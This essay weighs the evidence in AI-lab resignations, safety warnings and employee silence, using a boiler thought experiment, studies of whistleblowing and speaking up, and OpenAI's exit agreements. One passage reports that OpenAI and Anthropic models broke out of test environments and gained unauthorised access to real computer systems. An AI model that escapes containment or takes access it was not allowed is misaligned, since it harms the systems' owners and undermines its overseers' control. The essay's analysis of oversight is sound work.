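A *costly signal* is a sacrifice that someone would be unlikely to make for a message they didn't believe. When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. According to TIME, this put at risk shares worth about $2 million, which he estimated made up roughly 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI soon promised not to take such shares away, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused.

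His refusal is good evidence that he cared about being free to speak, but less clearly evidence for any particular claim, since he wrote at the time that he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. That summer he and other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter arguing that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight.

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic, and wrote that it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Scoop*, he had been at Anthropic for four months, and his shares would have become his to keep after six. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wrote that giving up the shares protected him from the accusation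 that he hoped to profit from the company going public.

It does so only for Anthropic, because Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI. If his warning hurts OpenAI, he loses money, which makes him more believable. But a sceptic who thinks dramatic warnings make AI companies look more valuable could still say that he stands to profit.

He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, but he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later. He was therefore making a forecast from what he knew of the technology and the competition, rather than reporting misconduct he had witnessed at Anthropic.

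A sacrifice is much stronger evidence that a speaker is sincere than that the speaker is right. In the boiler example, when a fifth of the engineers with no honest concern would warn anyway out of spite, a warning raised the director's estimate of the chance of a fault to only 10%. If the engineer gives up something that no merely spiteful colleague would, the director can rule out spite and return to 17%. A larger sacrifice can't raise her estimate further, because honest engineers also warn about 15% of sound boilers.

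People who stand to lose most of their savings by speaking out may check their reasoning more carefully first, and those with weak evidence may decide to keep quiet. A speaker's willingness to risk that loss is therefore probably some evidence that the warning is accurate, though people have also made enormous sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

Ball's rule of trusting actions over claims gives a resignation some weight. But resigning mainly shows what the person who left believes, just as launching a product shows that managers think it safe enough or are willing to take the risk. OpenAI's record of releases without a notable incident, which Ball also cited, is evidence about results, so it bears directly on whether the released models were safe. It is weaker evidence about the more capable models that Leike and Coxon were worried about.

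Long service also makes a leaver better informed but the departure a weaker sign of sincerity, because it usually means both more knowledge and more time to collect shares. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, observes that the longer people take part in something they later call dangerous, the harder it becomes to tell principled dissent from "retrospective absolution". Yet somebody who leaves after four months has had little time to see how the company behaves. An outsider who counts long service against one leaver and short service against the next will find a reason to dismiss them all.

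### Worried people, bigger budgets and free publicity

There are better reasons than a grudge to discount what safety staff say. I think the strongest is that people who already fear a technology are more likely to apply for jobs making it safe. A company would therefore have a worried safety team whether or not there was much to worry about, so the team's general worry is weak evidence. But this discount applies only to what people believed when they arrived.

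Self-selection into safety work can't explain a change of mind. Kokotajlo said he had joined OpenAI with substantial hope that it would behave more responsibly as AGI approached, and that he gradually lost trust in its leaders. Self-selection also doesn't fit Coxon well, since he worked not on safety but on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Selection affects management too, because people who doubt a product seldom end up running the company that sells it.

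Safety teams can also expect to gain standing, staff, money and attention when people think the danger they study is large, and Leike's complaint was partly a request for computing power. This is a fair reason to discount a team's estimate of how much it needs. It is a weaker reason to discount a warning that, if heeded, would end the team's own project, and weaker still when the speaker resigns and gives up the budget. But resigning can bring rewards too. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and someone who badly wanted an audience might give up some unvested shares to get one.

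The marketing objection is aimed mainly at the companies. Huamani reports that sceptics see AI companies' warnings about threats to humanity as a way to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon wrote that his own warning was not a "marketing stunt", but that denial is weak evidence, since anyone running such a stunt would say the same. In August 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had so far failed to deliver the benefits they had promised, and that critics should make that point instead of talking about messaging and marketing (quoted in Willison, 2026). That may be good advice to critics, but it doesn't show that the warnings have no commercial use.

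The objection is strong against a chief executive who says his industry's future products could be dangerously powerful, because he might well say so whether or not it was true. It is weaker against admissions of specific failures. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and both paused some of their evaluations. A determined sceptic could call even this a boast, but it is unlikely to reassure customers, and the owners of those systems could contradict a false account. Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, called the leading AI companies "lousy messengers" on safety but still thought it would be foolish to ignore them.

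The marketing objection is also hard to combine with the one about disgruntled employees, because someone with a grudge wants to hurt the company, not promote it. A critic who accuses the same former employee of both needs to explain which effect the warning was supposed to have.

The best criticism of Coxon was about his lack of evidence and had little to do with his motives. Forlini complained that he gave no proof or specific examples, and she quoted the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who said that Coxon had revealed no non-public information about either company's practices. An outsider can accept that he was sincere and still have very little to check.

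### Giving people too little credit for who they are

Listeners sometimes discount what a speaker says for reasons unrelated to evidence. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, a chapter of her book *Epistemic Injustice*, calls it testimonial injustice when a listener's prejudice leads him to give a speaker less credit than he otherwise would. She opens with a scene from the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, but her fiancé's father dismisses her with "there's female intuition, and then there are facts". Testimonial injustice wrongs the speaker as someone who knows things, and the listener may also miss the truth.

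She thinks listeners should match the credit they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. Discounting a team because it has raised many false alarms meets that standard. On her account, an honest mistake about someone's motives isn't an injustice. Nor is a merely careless one, though the listener is still at fault for the carelessness. So if Ball was wrong about Leike, that doesn't necessarily mean he treated Leike unjustly. Ball was reacting to the lost power struggle, not to the kind of person Leike was.

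However, "disgruntled" can become a label for a kind of person if people apply it to everyone who leaves a company and criticises it. Fricker describes a conference where most of the scientists thought philosophers of science were out of touch with real research, and so were likely to dismiss whatever the philosophers said. Safety researchers among product engineers could easily be in the same position. Fricker calls such cases incidental because the prejudice doesn't affect its victims in the rest of their lives, as racial prejudice does, but she says they can still do serious harm.

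She also argues that giving someone too much credit is not normally an injustice, partly because it doesn't usually leave less for anyone else. That seems right for most conversations, but it doesn't hold when two people flatly contradict each other. Fricker herself describes the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a black man's word stands against a white girl's, as a zero-sum contest. If the engineers say the boiler will fail and the managers say it won't, a director who trusts the managers more than their record deserves will believe the engineers too little, even if she isn't prejudiced against them.

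## What silence shows when speaking up is costly

Leike, Kokotajlo and Coxon all spoke out. Most of a company's current and former employees say nothing in public, and managers often cite this as a sign that the company is safe. This argument can be a good one. The boiler company's safety team warns about 60% of flawed models and 15% of sound ones, so it stays silent about 40% of flawed models and 85% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio of silence is 40/85, or a little under a half, so the team's silence lowers the director's estimate of the chance of a flaw from 5% to about 2.4%.

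If managers have made warnings so unwelcome that the team withholds five in six, it warns about 10% of flawed models and 2.5% of sound ones. Silence is then nearly as common for flawed models (90%) as for sound ones (97.5%), so it lowers the director's estimate only to about 4.6%. But a warning is still four times as likely for a flawed model as for a sound one, because fear has removed correct and mistaken warnings in the same proportion. A warning therefore still raises her estimate to 17%.

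Silence from many employees is less reassuring than managers might hope. The silence of ten frightened teams that had each tested the boiler separately would reassure the director only as much as that of one team that felt free to speak. Silence from people who never saw the test log adds no reassurance.

Fear may also deter weakly supported warnings more than well-supported ones. If engineers with a weak case keep quiet while those with a bad test log still come forward, the team might warn about 10% of flawed models but only 0.5% of sound ones. A warning would then raise the director's estimate of the chance that a model is flawed to 51%, while silence would still leave it at about 4.5%.

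The reverse can happen when managers already know about the flaw, since they have more reason to pressure the people who found it. If the team warned about 5% of flawed models and 5% of sound ones, the director could learn nothing from either its warnings or its silence. If it warned about even fewer of the flawed models, its silence would be a slightly bad sign.

The director usually won't know how frightened the team is, but she can learn something from a long silence. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the team is open, with the original warning rates, or frightened, with the lower ones. An open team would warn about roughly one new model in six, mostly by mistake. If ten models in a row pass without a warning, the chance that the team is frightened rises from 50% to about 83%. Silence about the first model lowers her estimate of the chance that it is flawed to 3.6%, but silence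 about an eleventh would lower her estimate for that model only to 4.3%. So if a manager tells her that the safety team has never objected, she has a reason to doubt that it would.

### Why people keep quiet

People dislike passing on bad news even when nobody has threatened them. Psychologists call this the MUM effect, from keeping "mum" about undesirable messages. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser, who named it, found in 1970 that people were more willing to pass on good news than bad. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed their experiment to exclude other influences, such as the messenger's relationship with the recipient or any obvious reward or punishment for delivering the news.

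*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes an experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Finders returned more of the cards that carried good news for the recipient, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. The finders had little to fear from a stranger, so fear of punishment can't be the whole reason people hold back bad news.

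Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in 2000 that some organisations develop a shared climate of silence. In their account, managers discourage dissent because they fear criticism and assume that staff are self-interested and that management knows best. Employees then learn from one another that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. The paper was theoretical, so it doesn't show how common such climates are. If they are right, a hundred colleagues may be silent because they have learned from one another not to complain, and the director shouldn't count them as a hundred separate opinions that the boiler is safe.

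Whether managers actually penalise people for speaking up seems to depend on what they say. Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, distinguished challenging voice, which aims to change accepted policies or practices, from supportive voice, which defends them. The Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* summarises his three studies:

- In 281 restaurants, people who spoke up in challenging ways tended to get worse performance ratings, while people who spoke up supportively got better ones.
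- In an experiment, 45 business students and professionals played managers and read what an employee had said. They rated a challenging employee as less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer than a supportive one, and were less willing to take up the employee's ideas.
- Fifty-one teams of four undergraduates planned how to supply a bookshop chain's new music department. Team members who challenged more got lower ratings, and their leaders endorsed fewer of their suggestions.

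Employees who perform poorly might complain more, which could by itself explain the restaurant result. The experiments help address this possibility. In the second study, all participants judged fictional employees.

A later study by Burris and others, covering 335 restaurant managers and more than 7,000 employees, reflects better on managers. According to the FIU Center for Leadership's *Are you speaking up and being heard*, managers generally thought better of employees who spoke up. The very low ratings went to people who believed they were speaking up a lot when their supervisor thought they were contributing little. Burris et al. (2022) acknowledge that the literature is mixed, probably partly because "speaking up" can mean anything from suggesting a new dessert to saying that the kitchen is unsafe. Safety warnings are mostly of the challenging kind, since heeding them means stopping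 or changing something managers have already decided to do.

Some managers are also worse listeners than others. Fradera (2014) describes research by Nathanael Fast and colleagues that began with a survey of 41 managers and 148 of their staff at a multinational oil company. The managers least sure of their own ability were the least likely to listen to staff and act on what they said. These managers arguably need the help most, so a board may hear less from the departments that should worry it most.

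Good relations between staff and managers don't guarantee openness either. The Mendoza School of Business reports a study in which employees who got on well with their supervisors were less likely to raise concerns about risks. So a director who finds everyone at the boiler works on friendly terms can't assume that she would have heard about the valve.

### Warnings that crews gave before air accidents

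People lower down in an organisation may be speaking up even when those at the top are silent. Cockpit voice recorders offer a rare chance to check what people said before a disaster. For *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (2021), Noort, Reader and Gillespie collected transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018, which killed 11,001 people. Their assistants went through 14,128 turns of conversation by captains, first officers and flight engineers. They marked each turn in which somebody raised a hazard or expressed concern, then read the next three turns to see how others responded.

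Somebody spoke up in all but two of the accidents, and one of those two was the bombing of Air India 182. Earlier research, much of it based on imagined or simulated dangers, suggested that people voice only about 44% of their concerns.

In 82 of the accidents, the coders found only good responses to people who spoke up, meaning that colleagues agreed with the speaker or acted. They found repeated poor responses in 33. Some captains did ignore their crews. On Kalitta 808, a flight engineer twice warned about low airspeed while the others were looking for a strobe light near the runway, and the plane stalled and crashed. Sometimes listening couldn't help. The crew of SAS 751 recognised that their engines were failing but couldn't fix them, because the engines had taken in ice.

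Crews listened less to junior members than to captains. Juniors spoke up less on flights where people listened badly, although listening explained under 5% of the variation in speaking up. Listening improved after airlines began training crews in teamwork in the early 1980s.

Noort and colleagues left out normal flights and near misses, so their figures can't show how often speaking up prevents an accident, or how often crews raise similar concerns and land safely. *Safety listening* (Pandolfo, 2025) offers some evidence of the benefits. In 412 incidents, listening to a concern helped teams regain an accurate picture of the situation, which made the incidents less severe. Token engagement with a concern is apparently not enough, since *Safety listening in high-risk situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) counts it as ineffective, along with dismissing the concern.

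Pilots are also unusual because the danger they discuss may kill them within minutes. A boiler engineer is usually worried about someone else's house, perhaps years from now. The 44% figure, though rough, may therefore be a better guide to her behaviour. If the boiler team's original rates describe how often its engineers have concerns, and they voice 44% of those concerns, their silence lowers the director's estimate to 4%, not 2.4%.

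The cockpit study also suggests another way silence can mislead a board. The boiler team might warn as freely as ever while its managers pass on only one warning in six. The director would then hear warnings about 10% of flawed models and 2.5% of sound ones, the same as if the team were frightened. A lack of complaints to the board therefore doesn't show that nobody has complained.

### How a predictable response helps retaliation

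Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, showed that promising to investigate every report can backfire on a board that wants to encourage reports. In their model, a principal (here, the board) wants to stop an agent (a plant manager) from misbehaving, and relies on a monitor (an engineer) to say whether he is. The board can't verify what she says, and the manager can threaten to punish her if the board intervenes.

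Suppose the board inspects a plant whenever the engineer reports it, and never otherwise. When an inspector arrives, the manager knows she made a report, even if he hasn't seen it. He can therefore threaten to ruin her career if an inspector turns up. If the threat works, she stays quiet, no inspector comes, and he never has to carry it out.

Now suppose the board inspects 60% of plants with a report and 30% of plants without one, so an inspection is only twice as likely after a report. If the manager had thought there was a 20% chance that the engineer would report him, an inspection raises his estimate to only 33%, compared with 100% under the old rule. His threat is also harder to keep credible, because he would have to punish her in 30% of the cases where she stayed silent, and so lose a good engineer who did what he wanted.

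To provide this protection, the board has to ignore some reports and inspect some plants for no particular reason. Chassang and Padró i Miquel argue more generally that a principal who responds too closely to reports can stop people from making them, so the response has to include some randomness.

A low count of reports is therefore hardest to interpret at a company that acts on every report and never looks otherwise. It may have no problems, or it may have very effective threats. Random inspections help with both difficulties, since they protect people who report and also reveal how often the silent plants have something wrong. (The director would need patience, because it would take tests on several hundred silent models to tell a 2.4% flaw rate from a 4.6% one.)

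The same idea works in surveys. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues worked with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. According to VoxDev, they asked 2,245 workers whether their direct supervisor had threatened or harassed them. They asked some workers, chosen at random, directly. For the others they used "hard garbling", which automatically records a random share of answers as complaints whatever the worker says. A supervisor who learns that a worker's answer was recorded as a complaint can't be sure that the worker made one.

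Researchers can still recover the overall rate because they know how many complaints they added. If they automatically record 200 answers out of 1,000 as complaints and end up with 248, the other 800 workers must have made 48 complaints, a rate of 6%.

| What workers reported | Asked directly | Increase with hard garbling | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% | about 6% |
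| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% | about 7% |
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 45% | about 14% |

When asked directly, workers therefore reported only about a quarter of the physical and sexual harassment they would report with some protection, and about two thirds of the threats. A manager relying on the direct survey would have been most misled about the rarer and more serious complaints.

The parallel with technical warnings is imperfect because an engineer can be wrong about a valve, whereas a worker knows whether her supervisor hit her. Protecting engineers who speak up would bring out more mistaken concerns along with the correct ones, but it would also make their silence more informative.

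### When colleagues won't back the person who reports

Often one report isn't enough, and people decide whether to speak partly by guessing whether others will. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, analysed how this can fail when the punishment for abuse is very heavy. A potential abuser then has good reason not to create several victims who could support one another, so a victim can expect little corroboration. People's reports depend so much on what they expect from others that they can carry almost no information, and abuse remains likely. One remedy is a lighter punishment.

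In *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, Ercole (2026) applies a related idea to Britain's National Health Service (NHS). About once a decade for thirty years, public inquiries there have described managers rejecting warnings and punishing the people who gave them. Reformers have mostly tried to protect the person who reports. Ercole argues that they have overlooked that person's colleagues, who often decide the outcome by backing the report, staying out of it or working against it.

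In his model, an employee reports a problem and each colleague gets a rough private impression of how serious it is. Managers can't judge this directly, so they investigate only if enough colleagues back the report. Giving evidence exposes a colleague's own conduct to scrutiny, which they could avoid by staying silent. When the problem runs through a whole department, nearly every possible witness has conduct of their own to explain.

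Each colleague backs the report only if the problem seems serious enough. The cutoff is

θ* = [k + φH + (s / (1 − s)) × Δ] / B

Here k is the trouble of giving evidence, φH is the expected harm from exposing one's own conduct, and s is the share of colleagues whose support managers require. Δ is how much better off a silent colleague is than a supportive one if managers reject the report, and B is the credit a supporter gets per point of seriousness if managers accept it.

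If k is 1, φH is 3, Δ is 2, B is 1 and managers want half the colleagues to back a report, the cutoff is 6. A colleague who rates the problem at exactly 6 would gain 2 by backing a successful report (6 in credit, less 1 in trouble and 3 in exposure) and lose 2 by backing a failed one. In the model, a colleague at the cutoff thinks success and failure are equally likely, so the expected gain from backing the report is zero. If managers want two thirds of colleagues to back it, the cutoff rises to 8.

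The formula does not include the original whistleblower's job security. Protecting that person's job can increase the number of reports without increasing the number that managers accept. An amnesty for colleagues who testify would remove the 3 for exposure, lowering the cutoff from 6 to 3. Ercole recommends an amnesty modelled on the leniency that competition authorities offer to members of price-fixing cartels.

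In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, the only witness is afraid to report, whereas he describes people staying silent around someone who has already reported. He cites an independent review of University Hospitals Birmingham, which described a climate of fear in which colleagues as well as managers labelled people who raised concerns as difficult or clinically weak.

An outsider who sees a lone complainant should therefore ask what colleagues would have risked by backing her. Suppose a colleague would normally back 50% of correct warnings and 20% of mistaken ones. If that colleague stays silent, the director should lower her estimate that the warning is correct from 17% to 12%. If fear of exposure cuts those rates to 5% and 2%, her estimate should stay at about 17%.

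The model also shows how silence can make the record misleading. Hospital managers change jobs often, and a new manager inherits a file that marks earlier reports "unsubstantiated", with no record of whether anyone investigated them. Suppose 80% of reports are genuine in a hospital with a good reporting culture and 40% in one with a bad culture, and that the newcomer assumes his predecessors properly investigated half of all reports. Each "unsubstantiated" entry then multiplies his odds that the culture is good by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. After three such entries, a newcomer who began 50% confident that the culture is good is only 30% confident, and so less likely to believe the next report, even if nobody looked into the first three.

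Ercole found no usable data on NHS hospitals, so he estimated none of the quantities in his model from data. The inquiries fit his account, but they would also fit a simpler one in which managers dislike bad news. His proposal suggests a test. If his account is right, an amnesty for witnesses should increase the number of reports that managers accept, not just the number they receive.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

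Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers set an unusually clear penalty for criticism, the loss of shares a former employee had already earned. Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken back any shares is less reassuring than it sounds, because a threat that keeps people silent doesn't have to be carried out, as in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model.

Exit agreements that discourage criticism could greatly change how much an outsider can infer from silence. Suppose twenty researchers leave a company, and each decides independently whether to criticise it publicly. Each has a 20% chance of doing so if the company's safety work is poor and a 5% chance if it is good. An outsider who started with a 50% estimate that the work is poor and heard no criticism could lower that estimate to about 3%. If exit agreements cut both chances to a tenth of those values, the same silence would lower the estimate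 only to about 42%.

Anyone reassured by the silence of OpenAI's former staff should therefore have lost most of that reassurance on learning of the papers. But they shouldn't have treated the silence as a sign of wrongdoing, because the papers deterred people with serious concerns, petty concerns or none yet, and applied whether a criticism was true or false. For the same reason, the papers were no ground for discounting the criticisms that did become public.

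The papers also can't explain the silence of people who still worked at OpenAI, who had jobs and promotions to think about. On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI released most former staff from their promises, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former staff of AI companies published their letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". In it, they asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously. Burga (2024) reported the letter that day in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*.

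The timing fits the idea that the exit papers had suppressed criticism, although the signatories may have started work on the letter before the release. The release made it less risky for former employees to speak, so their silence after May 2024 is better evidence than their earlier silence. It did much less for current employees, who had the most recent knowledge of the company. Six of the thirteen signatories withheld their names, including all four who then worked at OpenAI.

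## The difference between ignoring a concern and not being moved by it

Managers can be as hard to read as silent employees. Suppose the boiler team warns in May that the valve may stick, and the company launches the boiler in June without changing anything. An outsider sees a warning and then a launch, but at least five different things could have happened in between:

- The director never heard the concern. A plant manager kept the memo in his desk because he thought it would annoy her.
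- She heard it and didn't look into it. She read the memo on a train, wrote "noted" on it and turned to the next one.
- She weighed it and found it as likely either way. The files showed that this engineer had sent much the same memo about every model since 2011, flawed or sound.
- She had already allowed for it. The memo rested entirely on a test log that she had read in April, so her estimate already included it.
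- It moved her, but not enough to act. Her estimate of the chance of a flaw rose from 5% to 17%, and she would have stopped the launch only above 20%.

Of the directors, only the one who wrote "noted" ignored the concern. The one who never saw the memo didn't ignore it, but her plant manager did, and she shares the blame if she had taught him to expect trouble for bringing bad news. In the other three cases, the director considered the concern and launched anyway. When Ball said that Leike's thread hadn't changed his view much, he was claiming to have considered it.

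People who say they have already allowed for a concern may mean only that they expected somebody to complain. A director who knows the team's record can work out in advance that a warning would raise her estimate of the risk to 17%, but she still has to raise it when the warning comes. She can leave her estimate unchanged only if she already had the evidence behind the warning, or was certain that the warning would come whatever the state of the boiler.

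### When a belief justifies a pause

The director who would have stopped the launch above 20% needs a reason for that figure. If pausing would avert the whole loss from a flaw, she should pause when

probability of the loss > cost of pausing / size of the loss

After hearing the team's warning and a routine reassurance from managers who vouch for almost everything, the director put the chance that the boiler was flawed at about 15%. If postponing the launch would cost $2 million and a flawed boiler would cost $40 million in recalls and injuries, postponing is worthwhile when the chance of a flaw is above 5%, so she should postpone.

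Now suppose the new boiler replaces an old one that leaks carbon monoxide. If the company waits until spring, the old boiler will kill four people, but if the new model is flawed, it will kill twenty. Waiting is now justified only if the chance of a flaw is above 4/20, or 20%, and she still puts it at 15%. She should launch, even though she takes the warning as seriously as before. If the new boiler does turn out to be flawed, that won't show that she ignored the team.

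A manager who wants proof of danger before he will stop, as managers in effect did on the eve of the Challenger launch, will stop only if the probability of disaster is close to 100%. That makes sense only when a pause would do nearly as much harm as the disaster.

Thresholds can also reconcile statements that seem to conflict. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in September 2025, Ball said that even if he were 60% or 70% confident in a picture of the future, he would hesitate to recommend policies affecting many people based on it. In June 2026, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he said that a 10% or 20% chance of a sudden leap in ability, once AI systems improve themselves, was high enough for AI companies to be making plans now. Plans take little effort to make and are easy to drop. Ball thinks laws tend to lock people into whatever path they start on, so he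 can reasonably want more confidence before backing one. It is less clear that he should want so much more, because a catastrophe would also be hard to undo.

### Enormous losses

The formula's weakness is that the threshold falls as the loss grows, so anyone who can imagine a big enough disaster can apparently justify any delay. If the boiler engineer writes $40 billion in her memo instead of $40 million, the threshold drops from 5% to 0.005%, and she loses nothing by writing the larger figure.

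But the probability in the formula has to be the probability of that particular loss, and a larger estimate of the damage is not evidence that the damage will happen. The director may think there is a 15% chance that the valve will stick, but only a one-in-a-million chance that it will stick and destroy a town. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $40 billion is an expected loss of $40,000, which doesn't justify spending $2 million on a pause.

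A pause is also worth only as much as the expected loss it would prevent. If the company did nothing during the month's delay, and the chance of a $40 million loss fell only from 15% to 14%, the delay would save an expected $400,000 and cost $2 million. So a request for a pause is much stronger when it comes with a plan for using the time.

People can also imagine enormous losses from pausing. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, arguing that America can't pause AI development because China won't. If China pulled ahead, he said, "then nothing else matters". His argument has the same form as the one he was resisting, but it puts the unlimited loss on the other side. Once both sides claim an unlimited loss, the formula can't show which option is better, and they have to go back to arguing about how likely each loss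 is and how much a pause would change it.

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) proposes keeping safety restrictions narrow and aiming them at specific, measurable risks instead of hypothetical ones. That would deal with the engineer's extra zeros. But nobody can measure a new kind of failure until somebody has looked into it, so the rule works better for burdensome restrictions than for inquiries that take little effort.

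An objection to acting on one-in-a-billion chances doesn't apply to a large loss that is also fairly likely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Plenty of people think that figure is far too high, and they may be right, but then they should dispute the figure.

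### How much evidence there is

So far the director's estimate has been a single number, but two people can arrive at the same number for very different reasons. Suppose one valve in 20 has stuck in testing. If the next one sticks too, the failure rate rises from 5% to 9.5%. If 50 in 1,000 had stuck, one more failure would raise it only from 5% to 5.1%.

In *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his *Treatise on Probability*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) distinguished the balance of the evidence from the amount of it. The balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence determines the probability. He called the amount "weight" and held that new evidence always increases it, whether the probability rises, falls or stays the same. He admitted that even after much consideration he was unsure how important the idea was.

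The vocabulary has caused trouble ever since. Peden (2018) keeps Keynes's phrase "weight of argument" because "weight of evidence" can mean other things, and lawyers typically use it to mean the balance of evidence. Keynes himself later wrote that it would be foolish to attach great weight to "very uncertain" matters. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) recounts that he added a footnote to explain that by "very uncertain" he didn't mean "very improbable".

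The philosopher James Joyce argued in 2005 that the weight of evidence is reflected less in a probability itself than in how stable the probability is as more evidence comes in, as with the 20 valves and the 1,000. On that view, a concern can make the director's estimate less stable without changing it.

Suppose her 5% rests on results from a test rig, and an engineer reports that somebody fitted the rig's gauge wrongly. Nobody knows whether the error made boilers look better or worse than they are. If it made them look worse, the real chance of a flaw is 1%, and if it made them look better, the chance is 9%. The two are equally likely, so the report doesn't change her estimate of 5%. But an afternoon of testing with a working gauge would now move her estimate to either 1% or 9%.

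Keynes's claim that new evidence always adds weight sounds odd here, because the director has learned something and now has less to go on than she thought. His description of weight as a balance between relevant knowledge and relevant ignorance fits better, because the engineer has made her aware of something relevant that she doesn't know.

Whether she should check the gauge depends on what she would do with the result. Suppose that pausing this launch would cost $700,000 and a flaw would cost $10 million, so she should pause if the risk of a flaw is above 7%. If she doesn't check, she puts the risk at 5% and launches, with an expected loss of $500,000. If she checks, half the time she finds that the risk is 9% and pauses, at a cost of $700,000, and half the time she finds that it is 1% and launches, with an expected loss of $100,000. That averages $400,000, so the check is worth up to $100,000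 to her. She was right that the concern didn't change her estimate, but that was a poor reason not to check the gauge.

The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967, showing that a coherent decision-maker always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it (Torsell, 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, as had Janina Hosiasson in a 1931 paper that later writers mostly overlooked.

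The proof relies on the fact that someone who looks can still do whatever she would have done without looking. She therefore can't expect to end up worse off, and she can expect to do better if some possible finding would change her decision. If the gauge could only have moved the director's estimate to 4% or 6%, she would have launched either way, and the check would have been worthless.

Inquiries take engineers away from other work, and a board that investigates everything may get more trivial warnings. Good's proof also assumes that looking doesn't change the danger and that the person looking will respond sensibly to what she finds, which a board that panics at any bad number would find hard. The proof concerns what she can expect on average, since even a good check will sometimes mislead her. But managers who decline to look into a concern should be able to explain what the drawbacks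 of looking would have been. It isn't enough to say they didn't think the concern was true, because the director with the broken gauge didn't think her boiler was flawed either.

### Checking an honest "this doesn't change my view"

An outsider can't observe the director's thinking, but she can ask the director questions, and the director can ask herself the same ones.

One is whether silence would have reassured her. Before the team reports, her estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she might have afterwards:

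estimate now = (chance of a warning × estimate after a warning) + (chance of silence × estimate after silence)

The original boiler team warns about 17.25% of all models, which raises the director's estimate from 5% to 17.4%, and stays silent about the other 82.75%, which lowers it to 2.4%. The weighted average of the two is 5%, where she started, as the rule called *conservation of expected evidence* requires. So if the team's silence would have lowered her estimate at all, its warning must raise it. A manager who is reassured in March because the safety team hasn't objected can't dismiss its objection in April on the grounds that safety teams always object.

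A team's silence and its warning needn't change a belief by the same amount. The frightened team's silence hardly changed the director's estimate, but its warning still brought her estimate to 17%. So even if a manager is right that silence would hardly have reassured him, he can't conclude that a warning should hardly worry him.

It also helps to know whether the manager said beforehand what would change his mind. Suppose he agrees, before the engineers test the valve forty times, that five failures would stop the launch. If it then sticks eleven times, he will find it hard to dismiss the result as normal for a cold rig. But the condition has to be something that a real danger would probably produce before the disaster. If he asks to see a boiler that has exploded, his condition is clear, but it can't be met in time to prevent the explosion.

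Ball has changed his mind on evidence short of a disaster. He opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025. Within about a month of SB 1047's final amendments, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that worked through problems step by step before answering. Ball told 80,000 Hours that using it convinced him that such systems would improve quickly. He also gave some credit to better understanding between him and SB 1047's supporters.

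Another check is whether the person dismissing a concern can state it in terms its author accepts. "They're nervous about the valve" may not satisfy an engineer whose actual worry is that the valve sticks below freezing after a power cut. The director can find out by sending the engineer a two-sentence summary and asking whether it is right. Ball's reader failed this check by writing that Ball wanted people to ignore the safety team, a description Ball immediately rejected. It is hard to say whether Ball would have passed, because he wrote more about whether Leike was credible than about Leike's forecast that OpenAI wouldn't be ready for its next models. (Passing isn't proof of much, since a good lawyer can summarise an argument beautifully without giving it a moment's thought.)

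Finally, small updates add up. A report with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 raises the director's estimate from 5% to 6.4%, and she could fairly say that it hardly changed her view. Ten independent reports of that strength multiply the odds by 1.3¹⁰, or about 13.8, and raise her estimate to 42%. If she rounds back down to 5% after each report, each rounding error will be small, but she will still be at 5% after the tenth.

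She can avoid this by keeping a running total, as long as the reports are independent. Good news belongs in the total too. Ten equally modest reassurances would take her from 5% to about 0.4%, so a safety team that records every worrying sign but no uneventful launches will overestimate the risk.

### What became of Ball's test

In 2024 Ball said he would change his mind if there were a single example of a model behaving as people worried about extinction had predicted. This was a definite test, but it didn't quite answer the reader, who had asked what evidence would show that OpenAI was trivialising safety. Such an example would show that the danger was real, but it might show very little about how seriously OpenAI took it.

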